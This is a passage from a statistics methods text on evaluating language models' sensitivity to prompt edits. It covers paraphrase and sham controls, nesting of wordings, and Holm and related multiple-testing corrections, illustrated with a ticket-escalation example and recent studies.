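| 3 | 50 | 45 | 75 | +30 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 20 | +15 |
| 8 | 50 | 65 | 55 | −10 |
| 9 | 20 | 25 | 15 | −10 |
| 10 | 80 | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Mean | 40 | 45 | 54.5 | +9.5 |

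The ten contrasts replace the block differences in the sign-flip test. They add up to 95 points, and 104 of the 1,024 sign patterns give a sum at least as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. The irrelevant sentence accounts for 5 of the original 14.5 points. The remaining 9.5 points may be an effect of authority, but ten tickets are too few to be confident of that.

Testing each edit against the unedited version and comparing the verdicts does not show whether the edits' effects differ. The authority edit has a p-value of 0.027 and the sham, an irrelevant sentence, has one of 0.125. Although only the first is below 0.05, the researcher cannot conclude from this that authority matters and an irrelevant sentence does not.

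Comparing verdicts can also mislead in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study in which the older model GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain medication. Five of 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and gender were significant after correction. In four of the five, a paraphrase also had a significant effect, which they take as a sign that much of the apparent racial bias is general sensitivity to wording. But a significant effect of paraphrasing does not rule out an additional effect of race. In their direct tests, which are better evidence, GPT-2 Large did not deny treatment significantly more often to Black or Asian men than to white men, relative to paraphrases.

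### How many effects exceed paraphrasing

The main experiment in Yang and colleagues re-examines MedPerturb, a set of 100 short medical cases. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, answered three yes/no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations.

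The researchers first compared each edit with repeated sampling. They drew 10 answers to every version of each question at temperature 0.7. They then measured how far the edit moved the answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

P is the distribution of yes and no answers before the edit, Q is the distribution after it, and M is the average of the two. KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the two answers. On ticket 1 of the running example, where the escalation rate rose from 40% to 80%, the JSD is 0.12. A fall from 80% to 40% would give the same JSD, because the measure ignores direction.

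To test the mean JSD over all 100 cases, they shuffled the 20 answers within each case 10,000 times, as a researcher can shuffle calls within tickets. Cases with 20 identical answers add nothing to this test, so 7 to 80 cases were informative, depending on the model, question and edit.

The second comparison was with paraphrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reworded each case without changing its meaning, with a target of changing the same share of tokens as the edit did. The shares should match because paraphrases that change more tokens also change more answers. As the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%, the share of the 8B model's answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% on the home-care question and from 5% to 13% on the clinic question.

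For each combination of edit, question and model, the researchers used five measures of change to test whether the edit changed the answers more than its paraphrase did. The table gives the number of questions on which each edit had a significant effect. For paraphrases, this number includes every question on which at least one of the five measures was significant.

| Edit | Exceeds repeated sampling, 8B | Exceeds repeated sampling, 70B | Exceeds paraphrase, 8B | Exceeds paraphrase, 70B |
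|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender swapped | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Uncertain language | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Colourful language | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Of the 24 combinations, 14 had a larger effect than repeated sampling, but only two of those also had a larger effect than paraphrasing. Counting the five measures separately, 5 of the 120 tests against paraphrases were significant. Colourful language had the clearest effect on the 8B model's home-care decisions, where the share of answers it changed was 17 percentage points higher than for paraphrasing.

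The drop from 14 to 2 probably overstates how much of the effect is sensitivity to wording. The two tests use different measures, and it is harder for an edit to exceed a paraphrase's effect on average than to differ from the unedited prompt in at least one case. The researchers acknowledge this but do not estimate how much it contributes to the drop. They also note that rewording a medical case can change its meaning slightly, which would make the paraphrase comparison too strict.

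Matching also failed for large edits. In one 58-token case, the colourful version required 222 token changes, but the closest paraphrase within that limit had only 142 after 50 attempts. All the poorly matched paraphrases changed too little text, so they cannot explain why so many colourful edits had no larger effect than their paraphrases, but they could have made the effect of colourful language look slightly larger.

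#### The same comparison on other decisions

On 919 diagnosis questions from the medical benchmark MedQA, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers of a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and paraphrasing changed 14.1%. For a larger DeepSeek model, the gender swap changed 7.4% and paraphrasing 6.0%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.038). The gender swap may therefore have a small effect on the larger model beyond that of paraphrasing.

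Ignoring the direction of a change can hide a consistent effect. Suppose an authority sentence raises the escalation rate by 10 points on every ticket, while a sham raises it by 10 on half the tickets and lowers it by 10 on the rest. Both edits change the rate by 10 points on every ticket, so there is no difference if we compare only the sizes of the changes. The contrast e − s keeps the signs, and its mean is 10 points.

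Yang and colleagues used a signed measure, the change in log-odds, in an experiment where two Qwen models read 4,472 short biographies and chose whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to the alternative's. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. For the larger model, however, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did.

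The researchers did not use a signed test for DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different age, race and gender. None of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the effect of paraphrasing, but this does not rule out a consistent preference. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. The researchers had the log-odds for both the demographic edit and the paraphrase in each of the 70 scenarios, so they could have subtracted one from the other to get a signed contrast for each scenario.

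### Controlling for length and position

When an edit adds or removes text, the researcher needs a control that puts filler of the same length in the same place, because a paraphrase of the rest is a poor control. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) used such a control to study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question from documents found by a search. On questions that the model Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly, adding missing evidence corrected 197 of 600 answers (32.8%), and deleting passages that did not support the answer corrected 162 of 1,190 (13.6%).

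These rates include any answer that became right just because the prompt changed. All the original answers were wrong, so no edit could make a right answer wrong, and even a meaningless edit would tend to have a positive correction rate. The edits also changed the length of the prompt. In a separate sample, added evidence lengthened it by about 57 tokens on average, and deletions shortened it by about 451.

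In that separate sample, Du compared the added evidence with the same number of irrelevant passages from other questions. For deletions, Du replaced the unhelpful passages with other material of the same length. The average lengths of the matched prompts differed by less than 0.2 tokens. Adding the evidence corrected 22.3 percentage points more answers than adding irrelevant passages (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 26.7), and the corresponding difference for deletion was 10.1 points (7.7 to 12.6). Length and position therefore do not explain the whole effect of either edit. Because the samples differ, subtracting these differences from the raw rates would not give the share due to length and position.

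### Why one wording is not enough

If the researcher uses the same authority sentence on every ticket, even a perfectly matched sham cannot separate the effect of authority from the effect of that sentence's peculiarities, however many tickets there are. For example, "I am the head of operations here" may have an effect that "Our director has asked me to write" does not.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments on human language in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). Suppose a psychologist has 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, averages each person's reading times, and finds that they read the nouns faster. A test across people supports the conclusion that other people would also read these 20 nouns faster. It does not show that people read nouns faster in general, because the chosen nouns might happen to be more familiar, and testing more people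 would not fix that. A general claim requires treating the words as a random sample, but this analysis treats them as a fixed effect, as if no other words mattered.

Clark's remedy was to require evidence across both people and words. The researcher calculates one test statistic from the averages for each person, F₁, and another from the averages for each word, F₂. They combine as

min F′ = F₁F₂/(F₁ + F₂)

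If both F values are 8, min F′ is 4, so the combined evidence is weaker than either test suggests. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found through simulations that relying on only one of the two tests could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false alarms. They also found that min F′ was very conservative when words differed little.

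Raaijmakers (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, notes that Clark's critique profoundly affected how psychologists analyse such data. Psychologists can avoid much of the problem by using matched or identical items in both conditions. Pairing does this for the tickets in the ticket experiment, since each appears with and without the edit, but not for the authority sentence, which appears only in the edited version. With only one such sentence, the researcher cannot calculate F₂.

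The size of the problem depends on how much the effect varies between wordings. Suppose the average effects of different authority sentences have a standard deviation of 8 points. All ten block differences share the same sentence's deviation from the family average, so their spread does not reflect it. The standard error for a claim about authority in general is then √(5.08² + 8²) = 9.5 points, instead of 5.1.

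If authority sentences had no effect on average, a t-test at the 0.05 level would then give a false alarm in about 26% of experiments. With 200 tickets and 5 calls per version, the rate would be about 59%. Adding tickets increases the false alarm rate because it makes the estimate of one unrepresentative sentence's effect more precise.

### How shared wording makes blocks dependent

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, measured the same problem in simulated market research. A model plays a large number of shoppers, each with a persona such as "59, female, professor", and says whether it would buy a product after reading a message about it. Every persona sees the same set of wordings. If p_i is persona i's usual probability of saying yes, its probability with wording j is

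logit(p_ij) = logit(p_i) + u_j + ε_ij

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The term u_j is a shift that wording j causes in all personas, and ε_ij is a shift particular to one persona. The correlation between personas is

ρ = Var(u)/[Var(u) + Var(ε)]

This ρ is different from the intraclass correlation between calls, which uses the same symbol. If ρ is 0, each wording affects each persona in its own way, so the shifts average out over personas. If ρ is 1, each wording shifts all personas together, and adding personas does not reduce the error.

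For nine of the ten Mistral and Qwen models tested, the estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48. Helm and Priebe could not estimate ρ for the tenth because its output was always "yes".

To measure false alarms, they split 50 ways of saying that a customer wanted to buy sneakers into two halves and compared wordings from one half with wordings from the other. The product was the same, so any finding of a general preference for one half was a false alarm. With 50 personas, a sign test across personas gave false alarms in 31% to 72% of samples for the nine models, instead of 5%. With 10 personas, the highest rate was 32%.

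Their mathematical model does not fully explain this result. As printed, it applies the same wording shifts to both messages, so the shifts cancel when the messages are equivalent. In the data, the two halves were worded differently, so their shifts differed and did not cancel. The same is true of the ticket experiment, where only the edited version contains the authority sentence.

Helm and Priebe solve this by averaging over personas for each wording and running the sign-flip test on the wordings. On the sneaker data, this gave false alarms in 1% to 8% of samples across the nine models. They found that using 20 wordings with 5 calls each gave much more power than 5 wordings with 20 calls. The direction makes sense, but their figures for five wordings need caution. An exact test on five wordings cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 0.063, yet they report rejecting at the 0.05 level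 in up to 67% of samples.

A test across wordings would have the opposite flaw in the ticket experiment. Helm and Priebe's model assumes that the difference between the messages, in log-odds, is the same for every persona, but the effect of authority differs greatly between tickets. If the same ten tickets appear with every wording, their peculiarities affect every wording's average, and the test could make an effect specific to those tickets look general.

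### A design with several wordings per family

The researcher can avoid both errors by nesting wordings in tickets, so that each ticket has authority sentences that no other ticket uses. The variation between sentences then becomes part of the variation between blocks, which the sign-flip test already accounts for. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) similarly nests six paraphrases in each of 60 questions about a model's self-interest and acceptance of oversight. The analysis resamples whole questions because answers to paraphrases of the same question are correlated.

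The alternative is to cross wordings with tickets, using every wording on every ticket. This shows which wordings have the largest effects, and is the right choice when the claim covers only a short, fixed list. For the four families in the ticket experiment, a sensible plan would be:

| Family | Edited version | Control | Wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Sender has a senior position | Same sentence with a junior position | Nested, 4 per ticket |
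| Urgency | Matter cannot wait | Same sentence saying that it can wait | Nested, 4 per ticket |
| Text format | One of the company's 4 other layouts | Original layout with equally many harmless spacing changes | Crossed, all 4 on every ticket |
| Customer name | A different customer name | Original customer name, with the street name exchanged | Nested, 4 pairs per ticket |

The researcher should always cross the controls with tickets, so that every ticket has both sides of each contrast. Crossing the four layouts limits the claim about text format to those layouts. A claim about layouts in general would require sampling many more and nesting them.

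The original budget of 5,000 calls is enough for 25 tickets, with 20 calls per ticket in each of ten conditions: four edits, four controls and two separate runs of the unedited ticket. Each edit has 4 wordings, which get 5 calls each, and the calls for its control are divided the same way. Comparing the two unedited runs helps check for call-to-call variation.

For each family, the researcher averages the calls on each wording, then averages the four wordings within each ticket and subtracts that ticket's control average. This leaves 25 contrasts, one per ticket, for the sign-flip test. Treating the 100 authority sentences as 100 blocks would be pseudoreplication, because each ticket has four of them.

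Suppose the authority contrast has the same effect variance as before, 218, and the wordings of both the edit and its control have a standard deviation of 8 points. With nested wordings, the standard error is

√((218 + 64/4 + 64/4 + 4,000/20)/25) = 4.2 points

With four authority sentences and four controls crossed with all 25 tickets, the wording terms would no longer shrink with the number of tickets, and the standard error would be

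√((218 + 4,000/20)/25 + 64/4 + 64/4) = 7.0 points

Nesting is more precise because it samples 100 authority sentences instead of four, though someone has to write and check them all. The sentences are less likely to share habits of phrasing if several people write them, or if a language model writes them from several different instructions. The researcher should finalise the sentences and randomly assign them to tickets before making any calls, so that the results cannot influence which wordings stay in the experiment.

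## Holm correction across feature families

The ticket experiment ends with four tests, one for each feature family. If none of the four edits has any effect, each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With 20 feature families, it would be 64%.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a correction family, such as these four tests. Holm correction keeps this rate at or below a chosen level, usually 0.05, by lowering the p-value thresholds for rejection.

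### Holm's procedure

The statistician Sture Holm published the procedure in 1979 in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. For m tests and a target level α, the researcher does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger than α/m, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise, reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
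4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Do not reject that null hypothesis or any later one, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold.

Most researchers report the result as adjusted p-values, which they can compare with 0.05. They multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, until they multiply the largest by 1. If a product is smaller than the one before it, they raise it to match, and they cap all values at 1. In symbols, if p(i) is the i-th smallest p-value, the j-th adjusted p-value is the largest of min(1, (m − i + 1) × p(i)) for i from 1 to j.

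Suppose the two-sided sign-flip tests on the ten tickets give p-values of 2/1,024 for urgency, 14/1,024 for text format, 28/1,024 for authority and 420/1,024 for customer name. The table shows the Holm thresholds and adjusted p-values, along with those from two other procedures.

| Feature family | p-value | Holm threshold | Adjusted, Holm | Adjusted, Bonferroni | Adjusted, Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
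| Urgency | 0.002 | 0.0125 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Text format | 0.014 | 0.0167 | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| Authority | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Customer name | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 |

With Holm correction, the researcher can claim an effect for urgency and text format but not for authority. Authority narrowly misses the threshold and would have passed if 24 sign patterns, instead of 28, had been as extreme as the observed one. Its estimated effect is still 14.5 points, because Holm correction doesn't change the estimates.

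These p-values compare each edit with the unedited ticket. If the researcher tested authority against the sham edit instead, the p-value would be 0.10 before adjustment and 0.20 after.

### Why it works even when the tests are dependent

In Holm's proof, m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, but the researcher does not know which ones or how many. If the procedure rejects any true null hypothesis, let j be the step at which it first does so. The j − 1 hypotheses rejected before it were all false, and only m − m₀ are false, so j − 1 ≤ m − m₀. Rearranging gives m − j + 1 ≥ m₀, so the threshold at step j, α/(m − j + 1), is at most α/m₀.

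A false rejection can therefore happen only if at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value of α/m₀ or less. Each of them has at most an α/m₀ probability of this. The probability that at least one does is no more than the sum of these probabilities, which is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

The last step does not assume independence, which matters because all four ticket tests use the same unedited calls. If the model happened to escalate unedited ticket 3 less often than usual in those 100 calls, all four block differences for ticket 3 would be too high. When no edit has an effect, the sampling errors of any two of these differences have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a baseline. False alarms then tend to occur together, and without correction the chance of at least one is about 16% instead of 18.5%. The effects may also be related, for example if the tickets most sensitive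 to authority are also the most sensitive to urgency. Holm's guarantee holds in all these cases, provided each p-value is valid on its own.

### Other procedures and their guarantees

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/m, which is 0.0125 for the four ticket tests, and only urgency passes. It gives the same guarantee as Holm's procedure, which always rejects at least as many null hypotheses, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for the tests themselves. Bonferroni does make it easy to calculate confidence intervals that are all correct together with 95% probability. For authority, the interval based on the t distribution runs from about −1 to 30 points.

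Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among all claims made. The researcher finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, then rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones. For the ticket tests, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so urgency, text format and authority all pass.

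The guarantee is weaker, because it allows some false claims as long as they make up a small share of the claims made, on average. It also holds only when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's later version, which is valid under any dependence, would keep only the claim about urgency.

With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, clear effects elsewhere make it easier to claim a doubtful one. If the researcher had tested only authority and customer name, the threshold for authority would have been 0.025, and authority would have failed. It passes when all four families are tested because urgency and text format have smaller p-values. Under Holm correction, authority has an adjusted p-value of 0.055 whether two or four families are tested. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screening of hundreds of features that will be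 followed by a new experiment, but Holm correction is better when readers will take each claim as established.

A procedure from Westfall and Young's book *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing* (1993) can be more powerful than Holm's when the tests are correlated. Each ticket has four block differences, one for each feature family. The researcher reverses the signs of all four together, which preserves the correlations among them. For every sign pattern, they calculate a standardised mean for each family and keep the one furthest from zero. The adjusted p-value of the strongest family is the share of patterns in which this maximum is at least as far from zero as that family's observed value. They then remove that family and repeat the calculation for the rest, stopping at the first family that is not significant.

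The gain depends on how correlated the tests are. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first threshold rises only from 0.0125 to about 0.015. At the third step, with authority and customer name remaining, it rises from 0.025 to about 0.027, almost exactly authority's p-value.

In the authority data, the shared baseline accounts for only about 20 of the 258 squared points of variance in the block differences. It alone would create a correlation of about 0.08 with a family of similar variance, so any larger gain would have to come from effects that vary together across tickets. Joint sign flips also require the four differences on a ticket to be jointly symmetric. With a shared baseline this holds only approximately, but the approximation is good at 100 calls per version. Giving each feature family its own control removes the asymmetry that the shared baseline causes.

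### How many blocks the correction needs

With B blocks, the smallest possible p-value is 2^(1−B). For any of m tests to pass the first Holm step, this value must be at most 0.05/m. With too few blocks, no test can pass, even if the edit has an effect in the same direction on every block.

| Tests in the correction family | First Holm threshold | Minimum number of blocks |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
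| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 10 |
| 223 | 0.00022 | 14 |

Doubling the number of tests adds one to the minimum number of blocks. A researcher who plans for only the minimum will miss any effect whose direction varies between blocks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point mean effect, the ticket experiment needs 21 tickets for a single test. It needs 29 if the effect has to pass the first threshold in a correction family of four, and 39 in a family of 20.

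Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, report a result that could not pass Holm correction in a larger family, even though every difference went the same way. They tested whether agents, which are models that carry out tasks in software, notice when information changes during a task. In one experiment, the agent approved insurance claims under a policy whose reimbursement limit changed after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 1 of 10 claims correctly when it received no further information, and 9 of 10 when the software displayed the current policy again before approval. The outcome differed between the two versions for eight claims, and the agent was correct on all eight when the policy was displayed again.

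Eight out of eight gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, which was significant in the test that Kadu and colleagues had registered in advance. A Holm correction across 12 tests from the whole paper raised it to 0.078. For the result to stay significant with 12 tests, at least nine of the ten claims would have had to differ, all in the same direction, so at most one could tie. The researchers could have worked this out before running the agent.

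In a larger experiment from the same study, Claude Opus 5 booked the right clinic appointment in 2 of 16 cases when the software reminded it to check the location, and in 15 of 16 when the software displayed the updated location. The outcome differed in 13 cases, always in favour of displaying the location. The difference remained significant after Holm correction across the 12 tests (adjusted p = 0.003).

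Kadu and colleagues chose the 12-test family after seeing the insurance results, so they treat it as a sensitivity analysis and keep the registered verdict for Claude Sonnet 5. They report both verdicts in the abstract, which lets readers judge how much the result depends on the grouping.

### Which tests belong in one correction family

Holm's proof applies to any set of tests, so the researcher must choose which ones to include. This choice can determine whether a feature passes. If the researcher left customer name out of the correction family, authority would be the last of three tests. Its threshold would be 0.05 and its adjusted p-value 0.027, so it would pass even though its data had not changed. Anyone who has seen the results therefore has a reason to decide afterwards that customer name was a separate question.

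*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) openly shows how much the grouping of tests can matter. The researchers examined SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives up its answer when a user objects, and that includes an instruction about the format of the reply. They compared putting such an instruction in the user's objection with putting it in the original question. On 36 multiple-choice items, moving it to the question made Qwen2.5-3B give up its answer 19.0 percentage points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The difference between these two effects had a p-value of 0.0059, but whether it remains significant depends on which tests are included in the correction family.

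| Correction family | Tests | Rank of this p-value | Threshold | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | 4 | 0.0167 | 0.018 |
| Position of the instruction | 13 | 2 | 0.0042 | 0.071 |
| Whole paper | 41 | 18 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |

Gupta and colleagues use the six-test family because it matches the paper's claims. They argue that a correction should not penalise a hypothesis for having been replicated, or give a control the same weight as a main claim. This is reasonable in principle, because a control such as adding a sentence of irrelevant text doesn't give the researcher another chance to announce a discovery. But the argument would be more convincing with a plan written before the results, since the finding is significant under only this one of the three groupings.

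The number of tests matters less than how many of them have larger p-values. In the family of 41, 17 tests had already passed when the procedure reached the one with a p-value of 0.0059, so only the 23 tests ranked after it raised its adjusted p-value. A p-value of 0.0059 can pass only if no more than seven tests rank after it.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the comparison with free-form answers and a different pair of models, moving one instruction without changing its wording. The difference had the same sign but was smaller, at 6.1 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.0475. This result is borderline; a clear one would have been more informative than any argument about how to group the tests.

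#### Pooling 223 tests

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, changed a name in a question and recorded how the model's internal state changed. They then tested how well that change predicted the model's response to the same name change in a different question. For each study in the series, they fixed the correction families in a written protocol before seeing its results. Across the series, 159 of 223 tests were significant within their own families. Pooling all 223 tests into one family would reverse 26 of these conclusions.

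Three of the 26 come from an early study with ten independent units. The tests were one-sided, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/1,024. Each of the three has an adjusted p-value of 0.012 in the study's own family of 12 tests and 0.081 (83/1,024) in the pooled family. These values match a result in which all ten units agreed, which is the most consistent result possible. The three claims failed the pooled correction because the study had so few units.

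The pooled family of 223 tests also includes two that repeat earlier tests and so add no new claims. But 133 conclusions remain significant after pooling, so most of the paper's findings do not depend on the grouping. A list of the conclusions that change, such as the one Chen and colleagues provide, is more useful than a single total.

#### A rule for the ticket experiment

A workable rule is to write down the claim first and then include in the Holm correction every test that could lead the researcher to make it. In the ticket experiment, the claim might be "the model's decision depends on something that should not matter". A significant result for any of the four feature families would support this claim, so the correction includes all four tests. It excludes the comparison between two runs of the unedited tickets, which could not support the claim.

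Researchers could reasonably disagree about how to apply the rule. If a company commissioned the experiment to answer one question about authority, and the other three tests were secondary, the researcher could reasonably test authority alone at 0.05. But they would have to write this down before making any calls to the model, and keep to it even if the result for urgency was significant and the result for authority was not. Reporting all the uncorrected p-values as well lets readers group the tests differently and redo the correction.

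### A study with eight correction families

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, combined Holm correction with sign flips on whole tasks, much as the ticket experiment did. They tested whether reading an unrelated report changes a model's decisions. Their main experiment had 24 tasks, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one task, an arts centre has a new way of folding greeting cards, and the model chooses between trying it on ten sets first and using it on all eighty.

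Before the task, the model read nothing, a negative report or a positive report. For the greeting cards, both reports described an insurer's records of new procedures in workshops and factories. Procedures that worked at first later caused defects in the negative report and remained reliable in the positive one. Neither report mentioned the arts centre, and both stated that they were not recommendations for any particular workplace.

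Each model answered every task 120 times per condition, with 10 calls for each combination of six prompt formats and two option orders. Zheng and colleagues averaged these calls within each task and subtracted the rate without a report. They then enumerated all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) sign patterns. Claude Opus 4.7 had 23 tasks because a safety filter interfered with one.

The table shows how often each model chose the less cautious option without a report and by how many percentage points each report changed this rate. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

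| Model | No report (%) | Negative report (points) | Positive report (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9 | −0.1 (−8.9 to 10.0) | +19.0 (8.4 to 30.1) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7 | −5.0 (−14.8 to 4.4) | +24.2 (16.8 to 31.9) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6 | −14.9 (−28.0 to −2.4) | +24.6 (14.4 to 35.2) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2 | −31.4 (−44.3 to −19.3) | +13.7 (−0.5 to 28.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 | −19.1 (−31.0 to −7.7) | +26.3 (14.1 to 39.4) |
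| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | −49.9 (−65.3 to −34.1) | +17.0 (0.6 to 33.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | −36.0 (−55.2 to −16.7) | +36.0 (19.4 to 53.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8 | −40.1 (−57.3 to −23.2) | +42.0 (26.8 to 57.6) |

All eight models chose the less cautious option in fewer than half of the calls after a negative report and in more than half after a positive one. The presence of extra text alone could not explain this gap, because the two reports for each task are similar in length and style. Each task also has its own pair of reports, so the result does not depend on the wording of one report. But GPT-5.6 wrote all the reports from similar instructions, and several tasks concern the same invented arts centre, so the 24 tasks may not be fully independent.

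Thirteen of the 16 intervals exclude zero, but each is a 95% confidence interval that is not adjusted for the other 15 comparisons. Zheng and colleagues applied Holm correction to the p-values but did not publish the adjusted values for these 16 effects.

The researchers divided 158 tests into eight correction families of 2 to 72 tests, grouped by the question each test addressed. They state that they defined these families retrospectively. The 16 main effects fall into two families, with ten tests for the five open models and six for the three closed ones. The researchers separated open and closed models because the two groups may differ in training and because they used different interfaces to test them.

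Splitting the tests into families probably matters for only a few results. The effect of the positive report on GPT-5.6 Sol is the weakest of the six for closed models, and its interval suggests an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. If the other five effects pass their Holm thresholds, its threshold is 0.05 and it passes too. In a single family of 16, the three effects whose intervals include zero would probably rank after it, so its adjusted p-value would be at least 0.12. The largest effects would be significant either way.

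An interval can also exclude zero when the corrected test does not reject. Adding the sentence "When using external information, evaluate it critically" weakened the average effect of negative reports in the five open models by 5.2 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.8. The Holm-adjusted p-value in a family of six tests was 0.067. The main text describes the effect as a substantial reduction and gives the p-value only in an appendix. The reduction may well be real, but the evidence does not meet the paper's own standard.

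### The case against correcting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists think that researchers should not correct for multiple tests at all. Kenneth Rothman made the best-known case in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argues that researchers who routinely correct treat chance as the first explanation for everything, whereas scientists assume that nature has regularities. Correction reduces false alarms but also makes researchers miss more real effects. He would rather have researchers follow up some false leads than miss important findings.

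The ticket experiment shows why this objection has some merit. A second researcher who tested only authority on the same ten tickets and got the same 28 patterns could report a p-value of 0.027 without correction. It seems odd for the evidence about authority to count for less because the first researcher also tested customer names.

Correction is needed because the researcher selects which results to announce. Someone who tests four feature families and reports only those that pass has four chances to make a false claim, and readers cannot see the families that did not pass. Holm's guarantee holds however many of the null hypotheses are false, and the thresholds become less strict with each rejection.

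Holm correction reduces power, but using more tickets can make up for it. Going from one test to four requires about 40% more tickets to detect the same effect. If the results only decide what to study next, Rothman's advice not to correct is sensible, and the researcher can report uncorrected p-values and the number of tests. A published claim that a model favours senior customers needs stricter evidence.

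Gelman, Hill and Yajima raise a different objection in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (2012). They recommend estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model, a kind of mixed-effects model. The model treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull on noisy estimates. This reduces exaggerated estimates, which Holm correction leaves unchanged.

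If the true effects of different feature families vary around zero with a standard deviation of 8 points, the estimate for authority shrinks from 14.5 to 10.3 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 19. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the estimate shrinks to 5.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 12. The conclusion depends on how much the families' effects vary, and four families give little information about that. A statement of authority and a change of layout also may not belong in one distribution. Multilevel models work better for many similar features, such as 100 different authority sentences, but they don't guarantee a limit on the family-wise error rate.

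### Testing a family first and its single features afterwards

Once a feature family has passed, the researcher may want to know which of its features have an effect. The design with four layouts on every ticket gives each layout a block difference on every ticket, so the researcher can test each layout separately. They cannot separately test authority sentences that each appear on only one ticket.

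The researcher can test features in two stages. They first test the average effect of each of the four feature families, using Holm correction across the families. They then test individual features only in the families that passed, with a separate Holm correction within each. Correcting across all the features at once would make the thresholds very strict.

If no layout has an effect, the researcher can make a false claim about a single layout only after falsely claiming that the layout family has an effect, and the first stage limits that risk. If some layouts have an effect but others do not, the second stage limits the chance of a false claim within the family to 5%. This limit applies separately to each family with a real effect, so the chance of at least one false claim across all families can exceed 5%.

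To limit the risk of any false claim to 5% across all families, the researcher can use a fixed level of 0.0125 for each family's test and for the Holm correction among its features. Text format, with a p-value of 0.014, would then fail its family test. With four layouts, the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0031, which requires at least ten tickets.

Testing in stages might have changed the conclusion about the instruction to evaluate information critically. Zheng and colleagues put six tests in one correction family, covering two kinds of report and three summaries: the instruction in the system message, the instruction in the user's message and the average of the two. All three tests for negative reports had an adjusted p-value of 0.067. Under Holm correction, the uncorrected p-value for the average was therefore at most 0.0167. If they had planned to test the two averages first,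 one for each kind of report, the adjusted value would have been at most 0.033, which is significant. Switching to this plan now would be another choice made after seeing the results.

Testing the average first can miss layouts with opposite effects. If one layout raises the escalation rate and another lowers it, the average effect may be close to zero, and the researcher will never test the layouts individually. When opposite effects are plausible, testing each layout directly is better, even though the thresholds are stricter.

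### Holm correction cannot fix the wrong unit of analysis

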